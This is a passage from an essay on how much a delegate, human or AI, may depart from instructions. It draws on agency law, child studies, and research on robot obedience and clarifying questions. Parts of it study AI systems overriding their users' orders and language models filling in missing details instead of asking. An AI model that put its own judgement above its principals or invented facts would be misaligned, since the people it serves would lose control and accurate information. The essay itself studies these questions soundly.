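Martin and Olson's second study tested whether three-year-olds simply prefer handing over things that work. The experimenter wanted to throw the objects away, and the children tended to give her whatever she asked for, broken or not. In the third study, she sometimes wanted a broken object for an unusual purpose that it could still serve well, such as cutting a circle out of play dough with a cup that had a hole in it. The children gave her this cup for the play dough but usually withheld it when she wanted to use it as a cup. They also warned her, unprompted, when she was about to use an object that did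 not suit her goal.

The third study is the most informative, because the children treated the same request for the same cup differently depending on what the cup was for. But their task was easier than Ben's often is, because the experimenter told them her purpose and the fault was plain to see. They did not have to work out *G* from a bare request or weigh one doubtful report against another. Even so, they handed over the useless object on nearly a third of trials.

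Whether the children gave critical help depends on how we describe the task. If *a* was passing the requested cup and *g* was pouring the water, a child who passed the other cup replaced *a* and kept *g*. If *g* was just that the experimenter should have the requested cup in her hand, the child abandoned *g* and served *G*, as Ben does with the video link. Martin and Olson's term, "paternalistic helping", applies either way, because it covers any help that puts the person's ultimate goal ahead of the specific request. But the term is too strong for what the children did, since a child who passes the intact cup is not questioning whether the experimenter ought to want water.

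Yang and Liberman's *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* (2025) examined whether children expect the same of other people. Its two studies tested 502 children aged three to twelve with a story in which Alex asks Taylor for a cup without knowing that it has a hole. In the first study, when Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children predicted that Taylor would hand over the other, intact cup. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, so that either cup would do, 31 of 74 predicted this, which is no different from guessing. Older children were more likely than younger ones to expect the substitution.

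In the second study, Alex always wanted to drink, and the children also heard how Alex and Taylor got on. Of the 120 who heard that the two really disliked each other, 75 expected Taylor to give Alex the broken cup, exactly as requested. Many children seem to know something about malicious compliance, or at least to expect an enemy not to care what the request was for.

### Interests the delegator has not weighed

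Passing someone a better cup doesn't change her goal, but Martin has also studied children who override what a person wants. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* describes experiments with 100 five-year-olds. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers*, they heard about another child, Benjamin, in the next room. When chocolate would make the recipient sick, the children overrode a request for it if they could give fruit snacks instead, but not if the alternative was carrots.

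This is close to hyper-critical help, because the recipient wanted chocolate and got none, for the sake of an interest that the request left out. But the definition treats fruit snacks and carrots alike, while the children distinguished between them. One explanation is that fruit snacks still offer some of the treat the recipient was hoping for, and carrots offer almost none of it. The children may also just have thought carrots a poor thing to give anyone. Similarly, Ben could respond to the doctor's advice by booking nothing, or by arranging for Anna to join the meeting by phone. Both are hyper-critical help if he gives up the journey for her health, but the phone call gives her much more of what she wanted.

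The phrase "did not take into account" is also less clear than it looks. Martin's example of a paternalistic motive is refusing a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit smoking. The friend knows about this interest and has decided to act on it, but has set it aside for the moment. *Redefining User Expectations* covers such cases by adding that the delegator did not consider the interest "at least, in that specific interaction". With this addition, refusing the cigarette is hyper-critical help.

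If Anna had already considered the doctor's advice and decided that the meeting was worth the risk, Ben might still book nothing for the same reason. But he would then be overruling her judgement rather than supplying a consideration she had missed, which does not meet the definition of hyper-critical help. To know which he is doing, he has to know what she has already considered, and he can't learn that from her request for a ticket.

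Cantucci and Falcone's example of a museum visitor who asks a robot for the room with the Picasso raises the same difficulty. The robot could take her there, or it might suggest Michelangelo's room because the Picasso room is crowded and she is interested in the Italian Renaissance. It might also suggest a short break at the bar because her blood sugar is low, or call an ambulance because of her heart rate. They group these alternatives together as cases in which the robot considers interests that the visitor is not consciously considering.

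Calling the ambulance is clearly hyper-critical help. The break at the bar is nearer to over-help if she goes on to the Picasso afterwards, because she then gets everything she asked for and a snack as well. Sending her to Michelangelo's room is doubtful. She would miss the painting she asked for, and she presumably knows that she likes the Renaissance. Perhaps she has seen plenty of it and wanted a Picasso for a change.

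### Refusals, proposals and mistakes

If Anna finds on Monday morning that she has no ticket, she can't tell from this alone whether Ben was helping her. He may have refused because he was busy, or because the company does not let him use her card. In either case he adopted none of her goals, so his refusal was not help of any kind. If he refused because of the doctor's ban, he did it for her. One way to tell is to ask what he would have done without the ban. If her health was his real reason, he would have booked the train.

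An open refusal can still be more useful to her than silent hyper-critical help, because she can then book the ticket herself or ask someone else.

Proposing an alternative is different from carrying one out. Falcone and Castelfranchi include both when they say that a really helpful agent opposes the delegator's expectations by "either proposing or directly executing" a different action or plan. Suppose Ben texts Anna that the 9:00 is not running and asks whether to book the 8:30. If she says yes, booking it is literal help, because the 8:30 is now part of the task. If she doesn't answer and he books it anyway, he gives critical help. The robot's suggestions about Michelangelo's room and the bar are also only proposals until it leads the visitor somewhere she did not ask to go. Calling an ambulance is already an action, because the call sends the ambulance on its way. When Martin and Olson's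 three-year-olds warned the experimenter about an unsuitable object, they also left the decision to her.

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish misunderstandings and misreadings of the delegator's plan from the conflicts that arise when a delegate tries to help more than it was asked to. If Ben mishears "9:00" as "8:30" and books the 8:30, the ticket is the same as in the strike example and Anna still reaches Milan by noon, but he believes he is doing exactly what she asked. Since the kinds of help depend on what the delegate intends to adopt, this is a failed attempt at literal help that happens to achieve *g*.

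Ben can also depart from the request on purpose but for a mistaken reason. Perhaps he read yesterday's notice, and the union has since called off the strike. He has still given critical help, because he knowingly changed the action and achieved the result, though the change was unnecessary. If the 8:30 breaks down outside Bologna, he has tried to give critical help and failed. Anna might respond to the mishearing by putting her next request in writing, but if Ben relied on an old notice, she would do better to ask him where he gets his information.

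## Entitlement to depart from instructions, and conflicts over it

Even if the 8:30 is the faster train, Anna may be annoyed to find it on her ticket. The change might upset an arrangement Ben knew nothing about, or she might know from experience that the 8:30 runs late. She might also have no complaint about the train and object only that changing it was not Ben's decision.

Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that over-help, critical help and hyper-critical help all create an apparent conflict, because the delegator wants one thing done and the delegate is doing another. They expect most of these collaborative conflicts to end quickly, because the delegate means to help and the delegator normally expects the delegate to take the initiative, having explicitly or implicitly entitled them to do so. For example, Anna thanks Ben once she sees the new ticket and hears about the strike.

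In conflicts over a departure from instructions, whether the delegate was entitled to depart seems to matter more than whether they meant well. If Anna knows that Ben meant well, she knows he wasn't taking advantage of her, but she can still think he should have left her booking alone. If she had already agreed that he could change it, they have much less to argue about.

### What entitlement is

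Falcone and Castelfranchi define entitlement in a footnote. A delegate is entitled to a task when the two parties have common knowledge that the delegator is committed "not to oppose, not to be astonished, etc." if the delegate pursues it. Common knowledge means that both know of the commitment, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

An entitlement commits Anna to accept what Ben does, whereas their contract commits Ben to do the task. Promising not to be astonished is odd, since people can't choose what surprises them. The most sensible reading is that Anna gives up surprise as a ground for complaint.

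Taken literally, the definition covers only the delegated task, so Ben is entitled to book the 9:00 because Anna asked him to. To cover a departure, we have to replace the task in the definition with another action, as Falcone and Castelfranchi do when they describe the delegate as entitled to give "deeper help". We then have to specify the action. If Anna has agreed that Ben may rebook her when a train is cancelled, it doesn't follow that he may rebook her whenever he finds a faster one.

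The common knowledge condition requires more than both people knowing the same thing. Suppose Anna tells a colleague in the corridor that Ben can change her trains as he likes, and Ben overhears without her noticing. Anna and Ben now both know that she would accept a change. But she doesn't know that he knows, so he isn't entitled to make one, and a new ticket could still surprise her.

The simplest way to create an entitlement is to state it, as in "If the 9:00 is cancelled, put me on whatever gets in before noon." A role can also imply one. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives the example of a hotel owner who appoints Andy as manager. Andy may order more stationery from the printer without asking, and can possibly make some changes to the letterhead. He may not rename the hotel or commission an artist to draw a new logo.

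Past dealings can have the same effect. If Ben has twice moved Anna to another train after a cancellation and she thanked him both times, they both have reason to expect that he will do it again and that she won't mind. Her silence would be weaker evidence, because she may not have noticed the change or may have decided it wasn't worth an argument.

### Trouble for the delegator's goals

Falcone and Castelfranchi divide the conflicts that persist into two classes. In the first, the delegate's initiative threatens one of the delegator's goals, either because it disrupts the coordination between parts of her plan or because she and the delegate disagree about the action's effects.

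Suppose Anna has asked her colleague Chiara to meet the 9:00 train at Milano Centrale with the signed contracts. Ben books the 8:30, which goes to a different station across the city, so Anna arrives early and without the contracts. Ben changed one part of her plan without knowing that another part depended on it.

A disagreement about results can involve only Anna and Ben. According to the timetable, the 8:30 reaches Milan well before noon, but Anna takes it every month and knows that it is usually delayed outside Bologna while other trains pass. She and Ben want the same result and disagree only about whether taking the 8:30 will achieve it. Falcone and Castelfranchi count this as a conflict if Anna "knows or believes" that Ben's action will not have the results he expects. It is therefore a conflict even if she is wrong, for example because the railway fixed the problem last week and Ben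 has read about it.

More information would, in principle, settle either kind of conflict. If Ben had known about Chiara, he would have left the 9:00 alone, and if Anna had seen the latest punctuality figures, she might have been happy with the 8:30.

### Exceeding one's role

In the second class, the delegator objects because she thinks the delegate has overstepped its role. Suppose Ben rings the client in Milan and moves the meeting to one o'clock, so that Anna can take a later train and have lunch first. The client is delighted, and one o'clock suits Anna better too. She is still angry, because dealing with clients is her job and Ben is her assistant.

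More information would not resolve this conflict, because Anna and Ben already agree that the change was an improvement. Anna may still have good reason to object. If assistants can move meetings whenever they are confident of the result, she can't tell a client that a time is settled, and the client may start ringing Ben instead of her. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that serious conflicts are especially likely in organisations and between people in different roles. They also acknowledge that this class of conflicts "extends beyond" their analysis, which compares plans and largely leaves out rank.

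Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002), in *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*, count the systematic violation of norms and rules as a collaborative conflict when it serves the organisation, and they consider it very important for how organisations evolve. For example, Ben's company might require the travel office to approve every ticket change, but the office closes at five and trains are often cancelled after that, so everyone changes their own tickets, and the managers know and say nothing. By the definition of entitlement, the staff may well be entitled to break the rule, even though it is still in the handbook. However, a new manager who doesn't share this common knowledge could start enforcing the rule at any time.

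### Authority in the common law

Courts have dealt with disputes like these for centuries, and the law has more detailed answers than the theory of delegation does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises American case law on the subject. Courts consult it but do not have to follow it. It covers people who agree to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and it calls the delegator the "principal" and the delegate the "agent".

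Under the Restatement, a delegate has actual authority to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the delegator wishes it to do so. The belief must accord with the delegator's "manifestations", meaning what she has said or otherwise conveyed. This authority covers what she asked for or implied, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives as the delegate reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a delegate who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the delegator's expense.

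The Restatement also has a rule for interpreting instructions. If the delegate knows what the delegator means, it should follow that meaning. Otherwise it should read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty to her. So if Anna says "the 9:00" but means the 9:10, Ben should book the 9:10 only if he knows about her mistake.

A delegate's authority to do necessary and incidental acts has limits. Open Casebook describes a case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. A reasonable person would not think that a client who wants help with tax has also agreed to give up the right to a trial over something unrelated. Similar reasoning probably means that Ben may not take money from Anna's savings account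 to pay for her ticket, even if he can't buy it otherwise.

The delegate also has a duty to comply with all of the delegator's lawful instructions, and the American Law Institute's rule makes no exception for unwise ones. If Anna says "the 9:00 and no other", Ben has to book the 9:00 or decline the job, even if he is sure the 8:30 is better. His general duty to act loyally for her benefit affects how he should interpret an unclear instruction, but it doesn't allow him to override a clear one.

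Circumstances can also end a delegate's authority. This happens when the delegate should reasonably conclude that the delegator would no longer agree to the action. If Anna's meeting moves online and Ben hears about it first, he may lose his authority to buy the ticket, although she has never withdrawn her request. Following her instruction to the letter would then be the unauthorised act. (Losing authority to buy a ticket does not give him authority to do something else, so the video link in her office needs its own justification. It is probably incidental to her objective of attending the meeting.)

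The Restatement's rule on the scope of authority has no separate clause for emergencies, but its test depends on the circumstances when the delegate decides how to act. According to *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a delegate may act in an emergency without the specific permission normally required, if the circumstances were unforeseen and it is impracticable to reach the delegator. An Australian textbook published by Thomson Reuters describes a more drastic doctrine, agency of necessity, under which an emergency allows one person to bind another without that person's authority. Such cases are rare, and courts apply four criteria because the consequences for the person bound can be serious.

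### Departures in German and Swiss law

Civil-law countries, which rely more on written codes than on past cases, address departures from instructions directly. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, allows a delegate to deviate from instructions if it may assume that the delegator would approve "if they were aware of the factual situation". The delegate must first notify the delegator and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. The section applies to unpaid favours and, with some qualifications, to paid work.

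This is very close to the reasoning behind critical help, but the code also requires Ben to tell Anna before he acts. If he sees the strike notice on Sunday evening and she has her phone with her, he has to ring her. If she is on an overnight flight and only a few seats are left on the 8:30, he can probably buy one without telling her first.

Under the Swiss rule, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), delegates may depart from their instructions only to the extent that circumstances prevent them from getting permission and they may "safely assume" that the delegator would have given it. In practice the two codes will often lead to the same result, but the Swiss one is stricter towards a delegate who could have asked and didn't.

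The German code also covers people who look after someone else's affairs without any instruction, such as a neighbour who deals with a burst pipe while the owner is away. Lawyers often call this by its Roman law name, *negotiorum gestio*. The helper must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of her actual or presumed wishes. The helper must also tell her as soon as is appropriate and await her decision unless waiting would be dangerous. These rules could apply to Ben if he does something that his instructions do not cover at all.

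### Reasonable belief and common knowledge

In both law and theory, a delegate can be free to do more than the literal request, and roles and context help to determine how much more. The delegator's secret approval is not enough in either. If Anna would be happy for Ben to take over her correspondence but has never hinted at it to him, he has neither entitlement nor actual authority to do so.

Entitlement requires common knowledge between the two parties, while actual authority, the legal standard, requires only a reasonable belief on the delegate's side. Suppose Anna writes "sort out Milan for me", meaning the train, and Ben reasonably takes her to mean the hotel as well. He has authority to book a room, but he isn't entitled to under Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, because Anna never knowingly committed herself to accepting a hotel booking. The legal standard puts the risk of careless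 wording on the person who chose the words, while the stricter definition better predicts whether there will be an argument.

The law is also stricter about roles. Ben had no authority to move the client's meeting, so he broke a duty by moving it, even though everyone was pleased with the result. Anna may have no loss to claim for, and she can approve the change afterwards.

### Who pays when a departure fails

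Falcone and Castelfranchi do not say who should bear the loss when well-meant help goes wrong. If Ben was entitled to act, Anna can't complain that he took the initiative, but she might still complain that he did it badly. The codes are much more specific:

| What Ben does | Who bears the loss | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| While Anna is in the air, he buys one of the last seats on the 8:30. The union then calls off the strike. | Anna, who reimburses expenses that he could properly consider necessary | German Civil Code, section 670 |
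| He switches her to the 8:30 without ringing her, though he could have, and the change costs her money. | Ben, who has carried out his task in law only if he accepts liability for the damage | Swiss Code of Obligations, article 397 |
| Unasked, he pays a plumber to stop a leak in her flat while she is away, and the repair does not hold. | Anna, if taking on the job was in her interest and in line with her actual or presumed wishes | German Civil Code, section 683 |
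| Unasked, he sends her slides to the client, though he should have realised that she would not want this. | Ben, even if he was otherwise careful | German Civil Code, section 678 |
| Unasked, he smells gas, breaks down her door to rescue her and damages a cabinet. | Anna, unless he acted with intent or gross negligence | German Civil Code, section 680 |

In most of these cases, the answer depends more on what Ben had reason to believe when he acted than on how things turned out. In the first row, the new ticket was a waste of money, but Anna still pays for it because buying it was reasonable at the time. If Ben had relied on yesterday's notice when he could easily have checked today's, he would have a much weaker claim to his ninety euros.

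The slides case is the harshest for a well-meaning helper. If Ben should have known that Anna would object, he is liable for the damage despite his good intentions, even if he sent the right file to the right person. Good intentions matter more in the gas leak case, because someone trying to avert imminent danger has little time to be careful, and a strict rule might discourage people from helping.

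If Anna does not have to reimburse Ben for unrequested help, she still can't keep what she gained from it at his expense. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, she has to surrender whatever she obtained as a result. If she approves of the help afterwards, he can claim his expenses.

The theory of delegation leaves out outsiders, who can also suffer losses. Suppose Anna introduces Ben to the client as the person who makes her arrangements, but privately tells him not to agree to any paid talks. He agrees to one anyway. Under the Restatement, she may be bound by the agreement because her introduction led the client to reasonably believe that Ben had authority. She can then take up his disobedience with him.

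Employers are also liable for harm that their employees cause to others in the course of their work. The Restatement excludes harm done in an "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If Ben knocks over a cyclist while fetching Anna's papers unasked, their company is more likely to be liable than if he had been on his way to the beach. This distinction resembles Castelfranchi and Falcone's between a delegate who is trying to help and one who is pursuing private ends, but it can leave an employer liable for harm done in giving help it never wanted.

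### The objection from paternalism

Suppose Anna knows what her doctor said about travelling, has thought it over, and tells Ben to book the train anyway. He thinks she is being foolish, and he may be right. An anti-paternalist would say that a competent person's instruction about her own affairs binds the delegate even when it is unwise. It is her health and her meeting, and she will have to live with the result. If Ben obeys her only when he agrees, he is deciding whether she travels, and she never delegated that decision to him.

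The objection is compatible with a good deal of critical help. Ben may still argue with her or tell her about the strike, as long as he does not replace her judgement with his own and call this carrying out her request.

One reply is that some departures have the delegator's *hypothetical* consent. Anna asked for the 9:00 because she thought it was running. She would agree to the 8:30 if she knew about the strike, so Ben respects her judgement by booking it. Hypothetical consent is the test in section 665, and I think it answers the objection when the instruction rests on a factual mistake.

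It doesn't help Ben with the doctor's advice, because Anna already knows the facts and has made up her mind. He could say that she would agree with him if she were more cautious or cared less about her career, but then he is imagining a different person. Once we allow changes like these, "she would consent" means little more than "it would be good for her", and a paternalist could use it to justify almost anything.

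Prior consent is stronger in that the person actually gave it. Someone trying to quit smoking might tell a friend on Monday, "Don't give me a cigarette this week, whatever I say." On Thursday she asks for one. If the friend refuses, he is following Monday's instruction instead of Thursday's.

It is unclear why Monday's request should win if she is competent on both days. The law generally favours the later instruction. Under the Restatement, a delegator can usually revoke a delegate's authority by telling the delegate so, and in German law she can revoke a mandate at any time. The Restatement also allows someone to grant authority in writing that takes effect when she loses capacity, or that continues despite the loss. The case for relying on prior consent is therefore clearest when the person can no longer give a competent instruction, and the anti-paternalist objection does not concern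 those cases. On Thursday, the earlier request is still a good reason for the friend to remind her of it, and perhaps to decline to supply the cigarette himself, but it is a much weaker reason to take away a packet she has bought.

Advance consent can also be too vague to justify much. Under the Restatement, a delegator's consent excuses what would otherwise be a breach of the delegate's duty of loyalty only if it concerns a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The delegate must also have disclosed the relevant facts. The same caution seems sensible for departures from instructions, though the rule does not govern them. "Do whatever you think best about Milan" is good evidence that Ben may choose the train, but not that he may cancel the trip for the sake of Anna's health.

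German law does sometimes disregard a person's known wishes about unrequested help. Section 679 applies when, without the help, that person would fail to perform on time a duty whose performance is in the public interest or a statutory duty to maintain someone. For example, a neighbour might feed a child whose father refuses to, and claim the cost from him. The father's wishes are disregarded because of what he owes to others, so the section gives Ben no support for overruling Anna about her own health.

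None of this obliges Ben to book a journey that he thinks will make her ill. Under German law he can give up an unpaid mandate at any time, but he normally has to leave her able to make other arrangements. If he withdraws too late without a compelling reason, he has to compensate her for the damage. The doctor's warning might be a good reason to withdraw, but if he has known about it since Friday, it hardly justifies waiting until Monday morning to tell her.

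## Acting on the inferred goal, obeying, or asking first

Even if Ben has the authority to change Anna's train, he still has to decide whether changing it is a good idea. He can act on what he takes to be her goal, do what she said, or ask her first. The case for acting on her goal has four premises:

1. The instruction is a means to some goal of the delegator's.
2. The delegate knows that the means will fail, or that another would serve the goal better.
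3. The delegate cannot ask in time at a reasonable cost.
4. The delegator would endorse the change if she knew what the delegate knows.

If all four hold, it is hard to see what Anna would gain from obedience. But each of them can fail.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of most instructions, but an instruction can serve several goals at once and can come to serve new ones. Perhaps Anna picked the 9:00 almost at random from three trains that would have done equally well. She then told her host when she would arrive, and he arranged for someone to meet her. From then on, the 9:00 mattered to her because it was settled.

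The second premise contains two claims. Ben can usually establish that a train is cancelled by looking at a public notice. But he can't establish that another train is *better* without ranking the options by Anna's preferences, which he knows less well than she does. Feeling sure of either claim is not enough for Ben to know it, because he may feel just as sure when he is wrong.

The third premise is often false when people can phone each other. It does hold if Anna is on an overnight flight while the last seats are selling, and it holds for a guide dog, which can't consult its handler when it sees a car coming. But Mirsky (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that people may find questions intrusive if they come often or at a bad moment. And if Ben asks about every detail, Anna saves little effort by having him book the train.

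The fourth premise doesn't follow from the other three, because Anna may agree that the 8:30 is better and still want to make the choice herself. It is also a weaker check than it looks, because Ben judges what she would endorse from the same information he used to decide that the 8:30 was better. If he doesn't know that someone is meeting the 9:00, he will be wrong about both which train is better and whether she would agree.

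### What a question is worth

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose literal compliance is worth 0 to Anna. If Ben departs from the instruction and has read her goal correctly, she gains 10. If he has misread it, she loses 50. He has a 90% chance of being right.

| | If a misreading costs 50 | If a misreading costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 |
| Depart | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 |
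| Ask first | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − cost = 9 − cost | 9 − cost |

If Ben asks, he keeps the gain and avoids the loss, because Anna will tell him to book the 9:00 if he has misread her. When a misreading would lose 50, asking is better than departing unless asking would lose more than 5, the expected loss from a misreading (0.1 × 50). When a misreading would lose 100, departing is worse than obeying, so Ben should ask, or obey if asking would lose more than 9.

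More generally, if *p* is the chance that Ben is right, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, departing is better than obeying only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10, this threshold is about 83% for a loss of 50 and 91% for a loss of 100. The numbers are invented, but they show that even slight overconfidence can make departing a mistake. If Ben thinks he is right 90% of the time but is right only 80% of the time, then when the loss is 50, each departure loses Anna 2 on average, although he expects it to gain her 4.

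The calculation also assumes that Anna answers correctly. If she is right only 90% of the time, asking is worth 7.6 minus whatever is lost by asking, so it still beats departing from her instruction unless that loss exceeds 3.6. Even if asking lost nothing, departing would be better only if she were wrong more than a third of the time. However, her answer may be wrong for the same reason as her instruction. If Ben only asks, "Are you sure about the 9:00?", she will probably say yes because she hasn't heard about the strike, so he needs to tell her why he is asking.

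*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form of this reasoning to language models. The value of a question is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best choice now. An agent should ask only if this exceeds the value lost by asking. In the first column of the table, Ben's best choice without asking is worth 4, so the question is worth 5. In the second column, it is worth 0, so the question is worth 9. His confidence is 90% in both columns, so under a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 85% sure", he would depart without asking in both.

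Dong and colleagues tested a method for deciding when to ask the user a question in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. A model estimated the probability of each thing the user might want, simulated the possible answers to a question, and calculated whether the question was worth asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of games, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96 while never asking scored 0, so it was still asking questions that lost more points than they gained. The method also depends on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

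### When a robot that disobeys does better

Researchers had suggested since at least the 1990s that machines should sometimes disobey, and some had studied formally how to make them accept shutdown commands. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed the trade-off between a robot's obedience and its value to its owner. In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each aspect of it matters. The robot sees the order and then chooses what to do, but it cannot ask questions.

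The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a train, the features might be its price, its speed and the number of changes, and the weights, *θ*, are how much Anna cares about each. The human sometimes gives the wrong order, but she is less likely to make a costly mistake than a cheap one:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* given *θ* / *β*)

When *β* is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action. When it is very large, her orders are close to random.

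Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the expected value of what it does minus the value of what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any robot that improves on its orders must sometimes disobey them.

The robot can improve on Anna's orders because it remembers earlier ones. If she has chosen the cheapest train that arrives before noon forty times, and today she asks for one that costs twice as much and is no faster, she has probably made a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that combines all the orders so far into an average estimate of *θ*, and picks the best action by that estimate, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. The best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the human never errs. As it learns more, it comes to follow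 orders only when they are the best ones. It eventually gains the most from working for people who make many mistakes, but learns more slowly from them because each order reveals less about what they want.

Milli and colleagues built on work about the particular case of switching a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a machine has a reason to defer to the human if it is uncertain about its own objective. The strength of this reason depends on how reliable the human's decisions are.

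### When the robot's model of the human is wrong

The proof that disobedience benefits the human assumes that the robot's list of features includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which some features were missing. The robot was then less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

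Ben makes the same mistake if he considers only price and speed. Anna chooses the 9:00 because someone is meeting it, but Ben's model leaves that person out, so her choice looks to him like a slip. The less he knows about her reasons, the more irrational she seems to him and the more willing he becomes to overrule her.

Adding irrelevant features had the opposite effect, making the robot more obedient because it had more ways to make sense of an order. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of giving a robot too many features.

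They also suggest how a robot can detect that its list of features is incomplete. One simple kind of robot looks for the weights that best explain the orders it has seen. Given a single order, it should nearly always find weights that make that order the best choice. If it often can't, its list is probably missing something. In their simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while running this check on each, and kept obeying if the check failed too often. This improved its results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

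They recommend overall that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The experiments used simulated people whose mistakes followed a neat formula, so the results don't show how often a real delegate's model is good enough. They do explain why two people can agree on the mathematics but disagree about obedience, if only one of them thinks the delegate's picture of the delegator is nearly complete.

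### Do language models ask?

Unlike Milli and colleagues' robot, a language model can ask its user a question. Most research on whether models do so looks at requests with something missing, rather than clear instructions that turn out to be mistaken. But in both cases, Ben has to notice that he doesn't know enough to act.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found models ask too rarely and tend to make up missing details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Models could ask a simulated human for any of this information. With all the information provided, models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask,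 they solved only 4–24%.

The models could rarely have asked for all the missing information at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had just the task description. This fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's point that missing information often turns up only where the delegate is working.

Models have since improved a lot. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 a higher score than the April paper did, so leaderboard scores are best compared with each other. The best models now do about as well when they have to ask for missing information as models did in the spring when they were given all of it.

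Training probably accounts for some of this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and vice versa. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone was not enough, because the models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

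Instructions can still make a big difference, though not to every system. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues told OpenAI's coding agent Codex that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, and forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. This raised its success rate from 7% to 53%, and the number of questions it asked from one every two attempts to nearly five per attempt. The same instructions raised the success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only to 12%. The researchers explain the difference by saying that Codex responds mainly to being told that it must ask, and Claude Code mainly to the ban on inferring answers.

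### Asking at the right time, and asking what people can answer

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied when an answer is most useful. They gave agents tasks with information missing and supplied it at different points, whether or not the agent had asked. In one set of tasks, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned the missing part of the goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

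The pattern did not hold for every kind of task. In a set of programming tasks, learning the goal helped even near the end, and in simulated office work it made no reliable difference at any point. Still, learning the goal is less useful to an agent that has already built half of the wrong thing.

When Gulati and colleagues let models decide whether to ask during the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked waited, on average, until 43% and 50% of the way through. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often (3% of sessions compared with 11%), so asking more is not enough on its own to improve results.

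A question is also useless if the delegator can't answer it. A user reporting a software bug can usually say what error message appeared, but probably can't describe the internal state of the program's cache manager, even if that would help more. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, examined this problem in software repairs, where removing information from the problem report cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They trained a small model to ask for information that was both useful and likely to be available. It did as well as the much larger GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, about three per task instead of five.

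The users and their answers in these experiments were artificial. The simulated human in HiL-Bench always has the right answer to a relevant question and never gets annoyed, so the results probably overstate the benefit of asking. With a real Anna, who might be in a meeting or misremember, the best number of questions would be lower.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The size of the loss in the calculation depends largely on whether Anna can reverse Ben's mistake. If he keeps the 9:00 ticket and adds a refundable one for the 8:30, a misreading might lose her only 5 points. Departing is then worth 8.5 points, and asking first is better only if it loses her less than half a point. Ben can also hold a seat on the 8:30 and then ask her, which is often the best choice when seats are selling fast.

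Irreversible losses also undermine learning from experience. Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this is safe only if every mistake can be repaired. Otherwise the learner needs a mentor it can ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, it does nearly as well as its mentor and needs less help over time, even when some errors are irreparable.

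However, the agent has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Ben would notice if the railway changed its website. But he has booked Anna on dozens of trains, so nothing about this request seems new to him, and he can't know that someone is waiting for her at the station.

Being cautious about irreversible actions doesn't always mean obeying. If Anna tells Ben to delete a folder and he notices that it contains the only copy of her slides, obeying is the irreversible choice. Waiting until he has spoken to her departs from the instruction but causes very little trouble.

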